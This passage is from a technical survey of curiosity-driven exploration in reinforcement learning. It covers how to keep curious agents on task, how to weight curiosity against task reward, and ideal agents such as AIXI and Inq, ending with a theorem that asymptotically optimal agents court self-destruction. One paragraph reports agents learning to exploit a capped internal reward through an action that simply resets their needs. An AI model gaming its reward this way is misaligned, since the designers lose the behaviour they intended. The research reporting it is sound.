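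Removing the properties one at a time shows what each contributes. Without directedness, the agent reached an average of 1.2 targets in 5,000 steps, and in nearly half of the trials it reached none. Without the learned preference for the centre, it averaged 54.2, still far fewer than the complete agent. Without cessation, it went straight to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the trial, which prevented drift but also kept it from answering any other question. When Ady and colleagues replaced the cost of each move with a positive reward for reaching the target, the agent behaved almost the same, so the prototype doesn't need anything like the discomfort that Berlyne and Loewenstein attributed to curious people.

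On larger grids, the agent can spend most of its time where nothing is left to find, because every square it crosses while curious gains some lasting value, even if it was only on the way to a target. Ady and colleagues saw this on a grid 101 squares wide when they let the agent reappear at the bottom directly below where it had left the top, instead of always in the middle. In one trial, it visited the centre only twice in 5,000 steps and spent most of the other steps in an area it had once crossed on the way to a target. The value of such places fades, but far too slowly to help. On a grid 101 squares tall, the agent learned more slowly when the square that triggers curiosity was halfway up than when it was near the bottom row, where every trip begins.

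The prototype shows that the three properties can work together, but it barely tests whether an agent can resist distraction. While the agent is curious, it follows only the temporary values, so nothing can compete with the target. Ady and colleagues also gave it a perfect map and programmed in both the trigger and the target. They acknowledge that they did not address how an agent might notice that it doesn't know something, or predict what would answer its question. The agent's curiosity ends when it reaches a particular square, whether or not there is an answer there, so satisfying it requires neither knowledge nor belief, the two sides of the philosophers' dispute.

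### Information about one thing

A more general approach is to keep the information-gain formula but apply it to a single unknown. Let X be the answer to the agent's question. The expected gain from action a is then

targeted gain = H(X | h) − average of H(X | h, a, s′)

where H(X | h) is the agent's uncertainty about X given its history h, and the average is over the observations s′ that might follow. Suppose the question is which way coin C from the earlier examples leans, and beside the coin is a long row of sealed boxes, each containing one of eight equally likely symbols. Opening a box provides 3 bits of information, while the first flip of the coin provides 0.531. An agent that maximizes information of every kind opens boxes until there are none left. For the targeted agent, the boxes are worth 0 bits and the flip is still worth 0.531, so it flips the coin. The reward also ends by itself,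 because an agent that knows X can't learn any more about it.

However, rewarding an agent only for information about its target can make a useful step look worthless. Suppose two sealed notes each contain a 0 or a 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the question is whether the notes match. Reading one note provides 0 bits about the answer, because the chance of a match is 50% before and after. Reading the other note then provides 1 bit. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to read either note, although an agent rewarded for information in general would read both. Planning two steps ahead solves this example, but a real investigation may need dozens of preparatory steps that reveal nothing about the answer by themselves.

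The formula also requires a list of possible answers with a probability for each. This list is easy to write for a coin with two possible biases, but much harder for the splash on the wall, because few readers would have thought to include clergymen throwing soup.

### Goals, frontiers and taste

Other designs keep an agent focused through goals rather than a question. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) belongs to a line of research on agents that set their own goals, such as moving an object to a certain place, and choose the order in which to practise them. Having a definite goal for each attempt makes such an agent less likely to be sidetracked. But it can switch goals between attempts, and if it favours goals on which it is improving, it will tend to leave a hard one when progress slows. To get an answer to one question, a designer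 would have to fix the main goal and let the agent choose only the steps towards it.

The agent's choice of goals may also be limited. A survey by Cédric Colas and others, cited by Ady and colleagues, found that most work on one common way of pursuing goals used only goals similar to those the agent had already encountered. One exception is a system called IMAGINE, which combines words to describe new goals, somewhat as the reader combined ideas about walls and fluids.

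Go-Explore, a family of methods for hard video games, makes the agent return to a promising place before it explores. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier methods had two faults. The first is detachment, in which the agent loses track of interesting places it could have explored further. Suppose a curious agent explores the start of two corridors and then follows one of them to the end. The start of the other corridor is now familiar and brings no reward, so the agent may never go back to explore the rest. The second is derailment, in which the agent's own exploratory moves stop it from getting back. If the way back takes 50 exact moves and each has a 10% chance of going wrong because the agent is experimenting, it gets back on only about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰).

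In *Go-Explore* (2019), the agent collects "stepping stones" (interestingly different states), returns to a promising one, and only then explores from it to find more. The paper suggests that detachment may be a large part of why an earlier method scored only 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues report that Go-Explore solved every Atari game that had remained unsolved by the usual standard, and improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall by orders of magnitude.

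This is strong evidence that remembering where to resume matters, at least in games. But Go-Explore keeps the agent from forgetting unexplored places in general, while an agent with a question should forget most of them because they don't bear on that question. Ady and colleagues similarly say that specific curiosity suits huge worlds, where a learner has to be choosy about what it finds out. An agent could combine the two ideas by storing the places where it stopped investigating its question and returning to them.

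*SENSEI* (2025) guides the agent's curiosity with a separate vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. This model compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one, and the researchers use its choices to train a reward. The agent learns to reach states that score highly and then to explore from them towards whatever its world model is most uncertain about. Because the world model also learns to predict the score, the agent can rate situations it has predicted but not visited. In both test environments, it collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, a leading method that doesn't use a vision-language model, although task reward did not guide its exploration.

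A judge like this probably helps because it learned what counts as interesting from human pictures and text, so it favours the kinds of things people build tasks around. However, it doesn't give the agent a target or a way to tell when it has found out enough. In principle, one could ask the judge which image is more relevant to a given question, but the agent would then depend on how well the judge understands that question.

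### How strong should the tether be?

All of these designs pull the agent back towards something. A toy model, made up purely for illustration, shows what such a pull can do. Suppose that topics lie along a line with the target at 0, and that at each step the agent's attention moves one unit left or right at random. This is the random walk from the previous section, so after 100 steps it is typically 10 units from the target. Now add a tether that removes 10% of the distance before each step:

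new position = 0.9 × old position ± 1

The average squared distance, v, then becomes 0.81 × v + 1 at each step, because the random part is as likely to add to the distance as to reduce it. It stops growing when v = 0.81 × v + 1, which gives v = 1/0.19 = 5.26. The typical distance therefore settles near √5.26, or 2.3, however long the agent continues.

The tether also holds the agent back when it has a good reason to leave. Suppose it needs a clue 12 units away, such as a method from another field, and heads straight for it. At 10 units, the tether pulls the agent back 1 unit per step, which cancels the 1 unit it moves forward, so it can never reach the clue. The table shows both effects for tethers of different strengths.

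| Pull back per step | Typical distance when wandering | Limit when heading straight out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 after 100 steps, 100 after 10,000 | None |
| 1% | 7.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |

Weakening the tether's pull from 10% to 1% lets the agent go about three times as far when it wanders at random, but ten times as far when it moves with a purpose. With the weaker tether, it would reach the clue in 13 steps, compared with 12 with no tether. In this model, a weak tether works well for an agent that can tell a purposeful detour from idle wandering. It might be better to loosen the tether when the agent has a plan that leads back to the question. The prototype does something like this in a very simple way, since its temporary values measure the length of the route to the target and would allow a path around an obstacle.

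A tether also helps when a side topic attracts the agent. If 60% of its steps go towards the side topic, an agent without a tether moves an average of 0.2 units per step in that direction, so it is about 20 units away after 100 steps and 2,000 after 10,000. With a 10% pull, it stays slightly off the subject, settling at an average of 2 units from the target.

All of this works only if the tether stays attached to the original target. Suppose the agent restates its question every 100 steps, as a language-model agent might when it summarises its work, and each new version describes whatever it is then looking at. Each restatement moves the target by a typical distance of 2.3. After 10,000 steps and 100 such moves, the agent is typically 23 units from where it started, although it always seemed close to its target. Keeping the original wording and comparing each new version with it would prevent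 this drift.

If a question rests on a false assumption or nobody can answer it, a tethered agent will work on it more persistently than one that drifts. Transience would eventually end the pursuit, but a distraction is as likely to interrupt a good question as a bad one. The agent could instead use evidence to decide when to stop. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the question has an answer it can find, and that if so, each search has a 10% chance of finding it. The first search then has a 5% chance of success. After 22 failures, the probability that there is an answer to find has dropped to 9%, and the next search has less than a 1% chance of success. At some point the effort is better spent on another question. However, the calculation depends on the 10% estimate, and an agent that has been searching in the wrong place will give up on a question it could have answered.

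## How much should curiosity weigh against the task?

An agent usually loses some task reward when it follows up even a well-chosen question. How much it will give up depends on β, the weight that multiplies the curiosity reward before it is added to the task reward.

Suppose an agent already knows the way to the vest in the maze and passes a side room it has never entered. Looking inside takes 20 extra steps, and each step costs 0.01 of task reward, so the detour costs 0.2. If the room brings a curiosity reward of 5, the detour increases the total when 5β is more than 0.2, that is, when β is above 0.04. In general,

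threshold for β = task reward lost / curiosity reward gained

With β at 0.05, the agent goes in, because 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 it loses by making the detour. If the room's curiosity reward halves with each visit, a second visit is worth only 0.125, so the agent walks past and loses 0.2 only once. But if the room contains a television that brings a reward of 5 every time, the agent makes the detour on every attempt. With β at 0.03, it never goes in, even if the room contains a shorter route to the vest. The designer has to choose one β for all detours, even though each has a different threshold.

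### Exploring without a curiosity reward

An agent can also explore with no curiosity reward at all, if it can work out what information is worth to its task. Suppose one option always pays 0.6 per turn. Another option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, and a single try reveals which. With n turns left, the average totals are

try the unknown option first: 0.5 × n + 0.5 × 0.6 × (n − 1) = 0.8n − 0.3

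stay with the known option: 0.6n

With one turn left, trying the unknown option is a mistake (0.5 against 0.6). With two turns left, it is better (1.3 against 1.2), and with 100 it is much better (79.7 against 60). On average, trying it loses 0.1 on the first turn and gains 0.2 on each later turn. After that one try, the agent has nothing more to learn, so it never explores again.

The odds matter as well as the time left. If the unknown option had just a 10% chance of giving a reward of 1, it would be worth trying only with at least 14 turns left.

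Like planning for information gain, this kind of planning soon becomes impractical. With ten options that each succeed or fail with an unknown probability, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible tallies of successes and failures after 100 turns. Chen, Hong and colleagues note in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) that provably optimal algorithms exist for simple problems in which actions don't change the agent's situation. Nobody has such an algorithm for the more general problems that reinforcement learning deals with.

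Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose bounded optimality as the standard for AI, which roughly means running the best program for the agent's particular hardware and surroundings. They reject perfect rationality as the standard because no real machine can meet it. The best program for a limited machine may well include a curiosity reward. Lopes and Montesano describe work by Sorg and colleagues on the optimal reward problem. An agent with limited reasoning may do badly at a task if it pursues only the task reward, and better if the designer gives it a different reward.

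In the example, an agent that looks only one turn ahead always takes the 0.6, because the unknown option gives 0.5 on average. Its total over 100 turns is 60. A bonus of slightly more than 0.1 for trying something new would make it try the unknown option, which raises its average total to 79.7. The same bonus would mislead it on the last turn, when it can no longer use what it learns. If the bonus were larger than 0.6 and didn't disappear after the first try, the agent would keep choosing the unknown option even after learning that it gives nothing.

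A bonus equal to the future value of the information, 0.2 × (n − 1), would make the short-sighted agent choose exactly as the planner does. This bonus is 19.8 with 100 turns left and zero on the last turn. An agent that plans better has less need for such a bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) similarly treats curiosity rewards as signals of the value of information, and emphasizes that their design should depend on which environments the agent is likely to face.

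### A weight that suits one game may not suit another

Designers usually try several weights and keep the one that works best. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how well settings chosen this way work in other games. They added several kinds of curiosity reward to the same learning algorithm, tuned each one on Montezuma's Revenge, and then used the same settings in other Atari games. Every agent trained for 200 million frames. For comparison, one agent had no curiosity reward and explored only by making an occasional random move.

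In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent using random moves did poorly, while the curious agents consistently reached 2,500 points and an agent with a pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000. Curiosity made little difference in the other five games considered hard to explore, and in Gravitar random moves did clearly better. The researchers also tested the agents on the five games originally meant for training Atari agents, four of which are easy to explore. The pseudo-count bonus lowered the score in all of these except Seaquest, while prediction error and random network distillation did only about as well as random moves.

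Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that bonuses are generally harmful in easy games. Their results support this for pseudo-counts, but mostly show no benefit for the other two methods. They also deliberately tuned the bonuses to favour Montezuma's Revenge, so a smaller β might have done less harm in other games.

The right weight also seems to depend on the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues found that a count-based bonus led to quick progress in Venture, one of the hard games. Three years later, Ali Taïga and colleagues used a stronger algorithm and found that exploration bonuses had no visible advantage over random moves in such games. They suggest that better learning algorithms, rather than better exploration, may explain much of the progress in these games.

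### Fading and adaptive weights

One way to limit the damage is to reduce β over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes this approach and warns that a lasting curiosity reward may bias the final policy away from the best one. But a schedule fixed in advance can't adjust to what the agent has found. Suppose β falls to zero over the first 1,000 attempts. An agent that finds the vest on its tenth attempt is still partly distracted for the other 990, while one that hasn't found it after 1,000 loses its curiosity when it still needs it to search.

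Chen and colleagues, most of them at MIT, developed a method that adjusts the weight according to results. MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* explains the idea simply: an agent should be curious only when the task gives it too little guidance. The method maximizes the usual sum of task and curiosity rewards, subject to a constraint:

task score of the curious policy = best possible task score

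Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its score instead. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and both learn from it, so the task-only policy can benefit from what the curious one discovers. The curious policy's reward becomes

(1 + α) × task reward + β × curiosity reward

Here α is a number, never below zero, that the method adjusts during training:

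new α = old α − step size × (task score of the curious policy − task score of the task-only policy)

Curiosity now has a weight of β/(1 + α) relative to the task. If α is 1, the weight is β/2. Suppose the curious policy then scores 6, the task-only policy scores 10, and the step size is 0.5. α rises by 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, to 3, and the weight falls to β/4. If the curious policy later scores 14 against 10, α drops back to 1 and the weight returns to β/2. Since α can't be negative, the weight can't rise above β, which the designer still sets.

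Chen and colleagues first tried this on a small map with a task reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appeared at random places in the corridor on each attempt, so the corridor never became familiar. The dots distracted an ordinary curious agent, which did worse than an agent without curiosity. The adaptive agent did better than both. Its α fell during the first half-million steps, while the agent was looking for the task reward, and rose once the agent had found it.

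They then tested the method on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, using random network distillation as the curiosity reward. Their main measure was the chance that one method would outscore another, averaged over the games. The curious agent had a 49% chance of outscoring the agent without curiosity when its weight was fixed, and a 65% chance when the weight was adaptive. The adaptive agent also had a 59% chance of outscoring one whose weight faded on a fixed schedule.

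On a smaller set of games, Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for each game, and the adaptive method still did better. This suggests that the best weight changes during training. In most games α rose over time, so curiosity mattered less and less. In Carnival, though, α fell near the end of training and the score jumped. How hard a game was to explore didn't reliably predict the best weight. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a fixed weight that made curiosity larger than the task reward worked better there than one that made curiosity much smaller.

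The method's advantage probably comes mostly from games where curiosity is a distraction. In games where curiosity helps, the adaptive method's average normalised score was 436, compared with 385 for ordinary random network distillation and 427 for a version that rescaled the task reward. The uncertainty was far larger than these differences, with a range of about 109 to 875 for the adaptive method. The gains were less consistent in preliminary tests that used Pathak and colleagues' prediction error as the curiosity reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting value of α and the step size may need to suit the kind of curiosity.

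### Successors to the 2022 method

In a later MIT paper, *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) found a weakness in the constraint. They trained simulated robots on 29 tasks, such as opening a cabinet. Besides the task reward, the robots received hints that people had designed, such as a reward for moving towards the cabinet. The 2022 method beat training on the task reward alone, but not training on the hints alone. The policy trained only on the task reward was often so poor that matching it did little to ensure good performance.

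Lee and colleagues therefore required the combined policy to do at least as well as one trained only on the hints. Their method had a 62% chance of beating that policy. They report that it also works with curiosity rewards in hard-exploration tasks. The comparison may be easier to pass there, because a policy trained only on curiosity may score very low on the task, whereas people design hints to help with it.

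A single weight for the whole environment may also be too crude. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained a small network to choose a separate β for each state. The network raises β in states where the weighted curiosity reward tends to precede a high task reward, and lowers it elsewhere. For example, if an agent has to find a key to unlock a door, it might help to give curiosity more weight before the agent has the key than after it has unlocked the door.

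Nguyen and Nguyen tested their method on five small grid worlds, with five runs each, against fixed values of β from 0.1 to 2. In four of the worlds, the agent learned faster or more reliably than with most fixed weights, and in two of these β had fallen close to its minimum by the end. In the fifth, a large empty room with a single goal, the method had no clear advantage. The agent almost never reached the goal at first, so the network had almost no task reward to correlate with curiosity, and β stayed near its starting value. A method that learns the weight from task rewards can't help much before the agent has found some, which is when curiosity matters most. They didn't compare their method with the MIT one.

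### Keeping the two rewards apart

Some researchers avoid adding the curiosity reward to the task reward. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) describes an agent that makes several copies of its main policy and briefly trains each on a different curiosity reward. The agent then measures how much task reward the copies earn and changes the main policy so that future copies will earn more after the same brief training.

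Curiosity therefore influences where the copies explore, but only task reward determines how good they are. In both grid-like and continuous environments with rare rewards, the method did better than the alternatives Cho and Tran tested. The method has no β, but the designer must still decide how long the copies train. Cho and Tran used five updates and note that fewer would mean less exploration.

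Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose that an agent should switch between two separate policies, one that seeks information and one that seeks task reward. In its simplest form, their rule is

seek task reward if last reward ≥ last information value − η; otherwise, be curious

Information value measures how much the last observation changed the agent's memory, and η is a boredom threshold that stops the agent from pursuing trivial information. Suppose the last reward was 0.6, the information value was 0.9 and η is 0.1. The agent stays curious because the information value minus η is 0.8, which is more than the reward. If the information value falls to 0.65 and the reward is still 0.6, the difference is only 0.55, so the agent turns to the task.

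Peterson and Verstynen compared this rule with seven other strategies on simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between uncertain options. It matched or beat the others, though mostly by small margins. Its advantage was clearest in a deceptive problem, where rewards declined for the first 20 steps, and when the researchers set the agents' parameters badly. On a grid where agents followed noisy scents to food, it also reached the maximum reward sooner than an agent that added the two rewards together.

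However, the rule still needs a weight. Peterson and Verstynen assume that information and reward are equally important, so one unit of each counts the same. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of dollars would make them 100 times larger, and the agent would explore much less. Peterson and Verstynen's proof also shows that the rule is optimal for pursuing both information and reward, which is different from maximizing task reward. In the example with the unknown option, one try provides 1 bit of information. If a bit counts as one unit of reward, an agent that compares expected values would try the option even on the last turn, unless η was at least 0.4.

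Another approach limits the total reward an internal drive can provide. Some designers reward an agent for reducing a need, as eating reduces hunger, so the total reward in one attempt can't exceed the need the agent started with. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested whether this limit stops agents from exploiting the reward. Across several tasks, agents still learned to use an action that simply reset their needs. The limit also didn't improve exploration once the researchers accounted for other rewards they had added for reaching subgoals. These needs were not curiosity, but a capped curiosity reward could have the same weakness if the agent can influence how the reward is measured.

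### The best kind of curiosity also varies

An agent that seems too curious may have the wrong kind of curiosity for its surroundings. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six curiosity rewards in 135 kinds of artificial world, with 100 examples of each kind. The worlds consisted of rooms and corridors. Some had rooms that were easy to enter but hard to leave, and others had rooms where the results of actions were partly random. The researchers measured how quickly each agent found every place, how accurate its world model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

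Information gain was best on average for the first two measures, and novelty was best for the third. But the layout of the world could reverse this order. Agents that sought novelty were among the fastest to discover new places when most of the world was a single line of states. They were among the slowest when the same number of states branched like a tree, because they headed for places they had rarely visited and left many actions untested.

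Gruaz and colleagues then measured how long the agents took to reach a task reward. Agents that had sought information gain did best when the reward was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. When it appeared after 2,000 steps without announcement, agents that sought novelty did best because they kept revisiting every part of the world. An agent whose curiosity had faded by then might have missed the reward. A mixture of 75% information gain and 25% novelty was close to the best in all three situations.

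This mixture is the closest these studies come to a general recipe, but it balances two kinds of curiosity rather than curiosity and a task. The agents had no task reward while they explored, so the experiment doesn't provide a value for β. They also had perfect memories and planned with their world models, and the researchers tuned how random their choices were. Gruaz and colleagues acknowledge that agents with less memory or without planning might need a different strategy.

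Curiosity may also need a counterweight other than the task. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) combined information gain with empowerment, which rewards an agent for being where it has control. The test grid contained slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent that sought only information discovered the most places but often slid into the lava while studying the ice, and an agent that sought only empowerment never left its starting position. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more places per death than either of the others.

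These agents used a fixed description of each position. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested agents that learned their own world models from images, and combining the rewards helped these agents less. The learned models also created new problems. An agent that sought novelty could go back and forth between a few places because its internal description of them kept changing slightly, so they counted as new. An agent that sought information gain fixated on walls that moved at random, probably because its reward compared the model's prediction of a situation with its estimate after seeing it. For random events, the two keep differing even when the model has learned the correct probabilities.

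Afterwards, the researchers tested the agents on tasks in new grids. Novelty and information gain had prepared them better for predictable worlds, while empowerment had prepared them better for random ones. Agents that had combined information gain with empowerment generally did at least as well as those that had used only one. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest that future agents should adjust the balance to suit their environment, which would require another rule for setting the weights.

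## What would an ideal curious agent do, and would it survive?

When a curious agent fails in a maze, the cause may be its limited memory, imperfect world model or short planning time rather than curiosity itself. To exclude these limits, theorists study imaginary agents with unlimited computing power. Such an agent still has to learn what its surroundings are like, and some surroundings are dangerous.

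### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones with random events. An environment, ν, answers each of the agent's actions with an observation and a task reward. At the start, AIXI gives it the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of one that needs 13 bits. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by weight.

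No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. AIXI is a standard of comparison, like a frictionless surface in physics.

AIXI has no curiosity reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, and it may stop exploring permanently. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simplified example with two actions, which we can picture as buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button has a 50% chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 on every step from then on. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are weighted averages of the rewards, so a reward of 0.5 on every step has a value of 0.5.

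On the first step, there is a 25% chance that the right button already pays. Trying it once is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

where 0.45 is the value of earning nothing now and 0.5 on every later step. This beats 0.5, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries the right button at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the button will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent never presses it again. If the button starts paying at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life.

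The starting weights can also prevent exploration. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs small approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In one test, the agent began with a strong belief that the squares around it were traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever, while the penalty for waiting was only 1 per step. It stayed in a corner for the whole run, although the grid contained no traps.

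### Agents that want only knowledge

AIXI also needs someone to supply its rewards. Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) therefore proposed an agent that learns and plans as AIXI does but is rewarded only for gaining knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such an agent doesn't have to balance exploring against exploiting, because it only explores.

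There are two main versions, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a value function for each. Let e be everything the agent might observe until its lifetime ends, and ν(e) the probability of e in environment ν if the agent follows a certain policy. Let ξ(e) be the average of these probabilities over all environments, using the agent's current weights. In simplified form, the policy's values are

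entropy-seeking value = Σ ξ(e) × log₂ [1 / ξ(e)]

information-seeking value = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) × log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

The entropy-seeking agent aims for a future it can't predict, while the information-seeking agent aims for one that will show it which environment it is in. The information-seeking agent's value is the expected information gain described in earlier sections, applied to a whole lifetime and to every computable environment.

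If nothing in the world is random, the two agents have the same goal, because each environment gives probability 1 to one sequence of observations and 0 to the rest, which reduces the second formula to the first. Their goals differ when the world is random. Suppose the agent can flip either the fair coin B or the biased coin C from the earlier examples 100 times. The entropy-seeking agent values B at 100 bits and C at about 48, while the information-seeking agent values B at 0 and C at about 1.

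In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Even unlimited computing power doesn't solve the noisy television problem if the agent has the wrong reward.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the information-seeking version to fix this. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. So an agent may protect itself without any reward for survival. However, it can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect, and it may be destroyed while finding out where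 the traps are.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, although real computers can't run either agent, a program can approach nearly optimal versions of both. The program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a good one, but nobody can tell when it has.

### Hooked on noise

Aslanides compared knowledge-seeking agents on a 10-by-10 maze-like grid. In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", one square next to the starting point produced random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally. Aslanides designed the grid to trap the entropy-seeking agents, so the demonstration shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it would.

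In a second test, which had no such square, the only source of randomness was a dispenser, a square that gave a reward 75% of the time. Each agent had 200 steps, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs. In one condition, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. In the other, they had to learn about each square separately.

| Agent | Squares explored when only the dispenser's location was unknown | Squares explored when every square was unknown |
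|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −ξ(e) | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −log ξ(e) | 65.9% | 72.7% |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. All actions then had the same value, so it walked at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. Results in this condition varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points.

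The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser, so they also earned more reward than an approximation of AIXI that was trying to earn it. Aslanides could not explain why the approximation did so badly, and considered a bug possible but implausible. The entropy-seeking agents did well because the only source of noise in this layout was also the only source of reward.

### An agent that explores when it expects to learn

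Most people want an agent that does a task as well as learning. One demanding standard for such an agent is strong asymptotic optimality. In every computable environment, with probability 1,

best possible value from here − value of the agent's policy from here → 0

as time goes on. In other words, the agent must eventually act as well as one that knew the environment all along. AIXI fails this test because it may never press the right button again.

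Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed the first agent to pass it. They call it Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At most steps, Inq does what AIXI would do. At others, it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps that maximizes expected information gain. For each expedition, the chance of taking its next step is

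the smaller of 1 / (m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a limit that depends on the expedition's length. The limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 per step for two steps and 1/36 per step for three. Inq decides again at every step, so its chance of deliberately completing a given three-step expedition is at most (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656. This seems wasteful, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would keep losing a lot of reward.

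The proof of optimality requires the total amount Inq can learn to be finite. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by giving Inq a slightly stronger preference for simple environments than AIXI has. Inq can't keep expecting large information gains forever, so its chance of exploring falls towards zero. Once that chance is near zero, Inq would learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, so its predictions must be nearly right for every course of action, including ones it isn't taking, and it can choose the best.

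The proof also requires that Inq not keep becoming more far-sighted. A discount factor of 0.9 satisfies this, since rewards more than 44 steps ahead always count for less than 1% of the total. Inq is uncomputable, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

They tested an approximation of Inq against two other agents on grids with one dispenser, averaging the results over 50 simulations. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold. Thompson sampling picks one possible environment, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. All three did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the agents planned only six steps ahead. When Thompson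 sampling picked an environment whose dispenser was further away than that, it moved at random.

These experiments provide little evidence about the theorem's more ambitious claim, because exploring such a grid well mostly means visiting new squares. The grids also contained nothing harmful. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the standard does not account for harm. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns nothing afterwards meets the standard, because nothing it could do after that would be any better.

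### Curiosity killed the cat

A year later, the same three researchers proved that an agent with this guarantee is likely to come to harm. Their theorem covers any event defined by what happens to the agent over its lifetime, whether that is the agent's destruction or the discovery of a cure.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause it. More precisely, some recognisable situation must recur forever, and following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps from that situation must cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε above zero. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

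The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no way of acting in the true environment leads to a value that approaches 1, which would require nearly perfect rewards from then on. Occasional perfect rewards are allowed, even infinitely many. The theorem is that if this assumption holds and an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

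The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it pulls a lever 99 times and never again, although it keeps passing the lever. Now imagine a computable environment that is identical to the real one except that the hundredth pull brings perfect rewards forever. The agent never makes that pull, so it can't tell the two environments apart and would behave the same way in both. In the imagined environment, it would keep earning less than it could by pulling the lever once more, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

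The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. It also works for computable plans of any length. If each pull has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most about 0.005%. As the number of pulls grows, the chance of survival approaches zero.

An agent can do this even as it explores less and less often. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 7.5 times on average in the first 1,000 steps and 14.4 times in the first million. The total grows slowly but has no limit.

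Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall over its lifetime goes to zero. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. For any given event, it still either causes the event or stops getting regular opportunities to cause it.

One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out and might be missing out on a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the idea.

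### What the theorem leaves open

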